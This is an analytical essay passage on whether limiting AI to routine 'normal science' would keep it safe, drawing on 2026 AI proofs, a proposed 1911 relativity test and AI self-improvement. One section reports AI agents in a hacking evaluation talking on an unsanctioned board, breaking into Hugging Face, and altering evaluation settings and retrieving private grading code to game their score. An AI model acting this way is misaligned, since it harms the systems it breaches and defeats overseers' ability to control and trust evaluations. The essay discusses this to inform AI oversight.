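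These judgments are compatible. The proof answered an old question mostly with existing theories, and its novelty seems to lie in how it joins them. This reframes the method, perhaps importantly, but mathematicians still state the question and check the answer just as they did before. The assessment could change, because people are still working out how the proof works. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms and proves none of them outright. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

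The third result concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, which is about n³ with the schoolbook method. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that is enough steps for very large tables. Decades of human work had lowered the best known value to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes a trillion steps, a method with an exponent of 2.37 takes about 3 billion, and one with an exponent of 9/4 takes one billion.

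Normal scientists often know roughly what answer they will get, but here many expected the wrong one. The surprise did not change the framework, because the exponent still means what it meant before. It is too early to settle how much conceptual invention the proofs contain.

### A new concept inside a puzzle

Theoretical computer science has a clearer case of invention. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about large systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, in the arithmetic of remainders. It says that even if some solution satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1 percent is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

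Attempts to prove the conjecture had relied on codes, which write an answer redundantly so that someone can tell whether it is genuine by reading only a few symbols. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In her first reactions, which appear in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof invents a completely new code by a recursive construction, and called it "some alien craziness". She also suspected that a more natural code might work.

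Moshkovitz then spent several weeks studying the proof with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and other specialists. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the abstract of the talk she gave afterwards. She still thought of the innovation as a new code, but she now described it as "Hadamard with a noise test", after a code that specialists already knew. The construction had not changed, but it looked less alien once she understood it. An overseer who rated its novelty in the first week would probably have rated it much higher than one who waited a month.

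The new code is a reframing by any reasonable definition, since it added a concept to the field. The AI invented that concept because it needed one to solve a puzzle that somebody else had set. The Unique Games proof therefore supports Barnett and Gillen's claim that hard research needs conceptual invention, and it counts against premise 2 of the plan, that an AI can do normal science without the dangerous kind of thinking.

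Other results point the opposite way. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a problem computer scientists had regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for the more famous problem of P and NP. The result is, roughly, that no efficient formula computes the permanent of a matrix, although efficient ones exist for the closely related determinant. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate research program people had developed to attack a version of the question. Both combine a highly nontrivial compression step with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". The AI systems therefore succeeded without a new framework, although people had tried to build one for this problem.

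### Did shallow methods do it?

Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected mathematics to need less depth than science, and Ngo thought shallow systems would become good at research. This fits the record of general-purpose AI systems, which solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics before they did anything comparable in physics or biology. AlphaFold had largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes by 2020, but DeepMind built it for that one task.

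In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any human could. On this view, a proof is a path through a vast tree of arguments, and an AI that has read the literature of every field can search them all at once. To illustrate this, Zador mapped five computer-checked proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics and measured how widely each was spread. A proof scores 1 if all its steps lie in one field and N if they are spread evenly over N fields. The Riemann proof scored 12, the highest of the five, and 29 percent of its links joined steps in different fields.

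Zador acknowledges that he is not a mathematician, and software sorted the steps into fields using the names of files and results. Five proofs are also too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the problem. The comparison with Deep Blue is even looser, because Deep Blue had a short list of legal moves to search, whereas somebody had to think of chaining theta lifts before anyone could test the idea. Tao's remark about the Jacobian map illustrates the same difficulty, since nobody could have found that map by trying coefficients.

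Tao knew the problem well, so his expectations are informative. According to Zador, he said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October he thought it was still beyond AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. If Pasten is right about the dictionary, Tao correctly judged what the problem needed but was wrong that AI could not yet supply it.

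Yudkowsky, who in 2021 was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, took the proof as a grave warning. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He compared the result to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 percent, which is short of weapons grade, by a process that may go further. His two views do not conflict, because the earlier one concerned what a proof could do to the world and the later one concerns what else the same training can produce. But the later view makes the shallowness of mathematics much less reassuring.

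People posed all these problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that AI's successes in the spring of 2026 clustered around questions posed by Paul Erdős, including his 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mostly answers questions that specialists had already identified as central, such as whether every group is sofic. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes seeing on that list a problem he had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school.

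In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) gives a reason to think that answering such questions is only part of the work. He says the theorem he ranks second among his results takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. The achievement was in the preliminaries, which a system that only proves the theorems it is given would never have to produce.

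This fits the 2026 papers that place AI on the normal-science side of Kuhn's division, such as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. It also fits Battleday and Gershman's view that the hard part is coming up with the problem. None of the results described here changed what mathematicians count as a good question or a valid proof.

But these systems produced proofs that people had asked for, so their record shows only what they did when someone set a problem with a checkable answer. We can't tell from it whether they could replace a framework, because nobody knows how to set that as a problem and check the answer.

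### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Free Press Journal* described the proposal in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). The test would be very useful for assessing the confinement plan because it requires a framework change whose result people already know. Examiners can compare the model's theory with Einstein's and check whether it explains the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

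The 1911 date makes the test easier, because physicists already had special relativity, Hermann Minkowski's description of space and time as a single geometry, and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces. A model with this knowledge would have to finish a revolution already under way. There is currently no measure of how large a reframing a model can manage. Examiners could get a rough one by moving the date back to 1907 or 1904, which would make the test harder, and finding the earliest date at which a model still succeeds.

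Experiments with date-limited models have not come close to this. In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on English text published before 1931. To test whether it could learn something its training text had never described, they showed it a few Python programs and asked it to write new ones. It did far worse than a similar model trained on the modern web. Its correct answers were mostly one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, it turned a program that encodes a message by shifting letters into one that decodes it, which only required changing an addition to a subtraction. Some knowledge of later events had also leaked into its training text.

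Results like these are weak evidence in either direction. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a leading model now trains on, so a model could fail because it had too little training data. A model could also succeed because a single misdated textbook in its training data contained the answer. A convincing success would still matter more for the plan than a failure, because it would show that a system trained only on the old framework could produce the new one. Premise 2 would then be false for any system that strong.

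### Novel and harmful are different things

The plan's second assumption is that danger lies at the novel end. Novelty and harm can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Measuring the gravitational constant more precisely | Turning a known kind of software flaw into a working attack |
| **Novel** | Inventing the code in the Unique Games proof | Discovering that uranium nuclei can split |

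The plan permits the top row and forbids the bottom one, so it is right about the gravitational constant and uranium and wrong about the other two. But a rule applied at the start would have let the uranium work proceed, because Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann began with a routine problem in chemical separation. In December 1938 they showed that uranium struck by neutrons produces barium, a much lighter element. Physicists had believed that neutrons could only chip small pieces off a nucleus or make it slightly heavier, and for four years they had explained similar products as new heavy elements. The discovery upset that shared assumption and led to a bomb within seven years.

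Four examples do not show how common each combination is. The plan could still work despite some harms from routine work if most of the danger, or the worst of it, came from novel work. But the best-documented dangers from AI in 2026 came from routine work, in the top right of the table.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. The organizations were given the model so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

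Exploiting a security flaw is close to Kuhn's idea of a puzzle, because the attacker knows what kind of solution to look for and the attack either works or fails. An attack may well be new in the way a Go strategy can be, but it doesn't change the principles on which computers work. The same skill at searching for something that passes a test seems useful in mathematics. Claude Fable, which contributed to the Jacobian counterexample, belongs to the same class of model as Mythos. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June, it added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A limit on novelty could not have replaced these safeguards, because it would not distinguish a hard problem in algebra from a hard problem in breaking into a computer.

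The capability thresholds discussed above restrict a model by its abilities, which protects against people who would misuse it. An incident in July 2026 was a different kind of failure, because nobody had asked for the harm. OpenAI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity evaluation, a bounded test with a score, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

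According to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on July 19 five agents built on the work of other agents to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

This is an example of consequentialist planning inside a puzzle. The test had a standard for success, as Kuhn says puzzles do, and an agent that wants a high score has reason to find out how the scoring works. In 2021 Yudkowsky attributed the benefit of some training methods to their tasks being bounded, but the bounded task in this test did not limit the means the agents used to pursue it. The evidence covers one company's systems in one kind of test, and the test was about hacking, so the agents already had the relevant skills. Agents on a chemistry project might have behaved better. Still, an overseer looking for new frameworks would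 have found nothing worrying in the assignment.

The ordinary rule against breaking into computers forbade what the five agents did, and they broke it. A defender of the plan could point out that a strict rule against reframing would also have forbidden it, since the agents changed a standard and any change to a standard is a reframing. But the agents might have broken that rule too.

### AI research as the hardest case

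Routine work in most sciences adds to what people know, but in AI research it can also improve the AI that does the work. An AI that spends a year making training slightly more efficient, in thousands of permitted steps, may leave the concepts and standards of machine learning unchanged. Its successor, trained with those improvements, may still be able to do things the plan was meant to prevent. Cumulative drift would be close to zero, so an overseer who tracked it would see nothing wrong.

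How much this matters depends on how far small improvements can go. A public contest gives a view of it on a small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, contestants train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as they can on eight processors. The starting time was 45 minutes, and within a year about twenty successive records had brought it under three minutes. On average, then, each record cut the remaining time by about 13 percent, and together they made training 15 times faster:

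45 × 0.873²⁰ ≈ 3.

Some of the gains came from new methods, such as Muon, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting the network's weights), and others from tuning and faster code. Contestants kept the same basic design, the transformer, and the same test throughout. The contest offers only suggestive evidence about leading models, because a trick that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, and reaching a fixed score faster is not the same as building a more capable system.

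Larger changes in AI can also look routine when they arrive. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper about machine translation. Translation networks of the time read a sentence one word at a time, and many also used attention, a mechanism for weighing the relevance of other words. The researchers kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading. The transformer now underlies almost every leading language model, but a reviewer would have seen a paper with better scores on a standard translation test. Planck's omission of the last step in a familiar calculation would have looked just as modest.

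Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

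That last figure may explain much of the rest. Suppose every change used to take the same amount of human time, and changes made without human involvement now take none. If people still spend the old amount of time on 88 percent of changes, the work speeds up by a factor of at most 1/0.88, or about 1.14. The factor would be 2 if people worked on half the changes and 10 if they worked on a tenth. The gain could already be larger than 1.14, because steering a change takes less time than writing it. But the arithmetic shows why AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster, and why the speed could rise abruptly as the last human tasks disappear.

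This may already be changing. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but more recent. Yudkowsky's comment on the Riemann proof is also relevant, because he listed making AI better at making AI among the things that people can definitely test.

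The human share of code changes is a more useful measure for the confinement plan than the novelty of any single change. It shows how much of the work people still direct, and a developer can track its decline. A rule against framework change would allow the share to fall from 88 percent to zero as long as each change was routine.

### What a limit on novelty would still protect against

If routine work can be this dangerous, the plan cannot be the main defense. People can write rules that target known dangers directly, such as rules to refuse requests for help with hacking, keep agents off the open internet during evaluations, and require a person to approve any training run. These rules apply to both routine and novel work.

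Lists of hazardous research miss dangers that nobody has thought of yet. In 1937 no such list would have included bombarding uranium with neutrons to study the products. A limit on novelty doesn't depend on a list. It would stop an AI whose results no longer made sense in the accepted framework, which would give people time to ask what the results could be used for. It would have caught Hahn and Strassmann's result, but not their plan to bombard uranium and study the products.

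Confining AI to normal science would also help overseers understand its work. Moshkovitz and other leading specialists needed weeks to understand one new code in one proof. If AI systems introduced new concepts at that rate in virology, with no formal proof to verify them, nobody could tell whether the next experiment was safe. The protection is partial, because even without new concepts an AI can produce more work than its overseers can check. The original Riemann proof was 17 million lines long, so nobody could have read it even if its ideas had all been familiar.

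Both protections amount to a pause, which works only if everyone observes it. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw that splitting uranium might lead to a bomb, asked his colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions secret. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that spring. A developer has far more control over its own AI than Szilard had over his colleagues, but it can't control what a rival publishes any more than he could.
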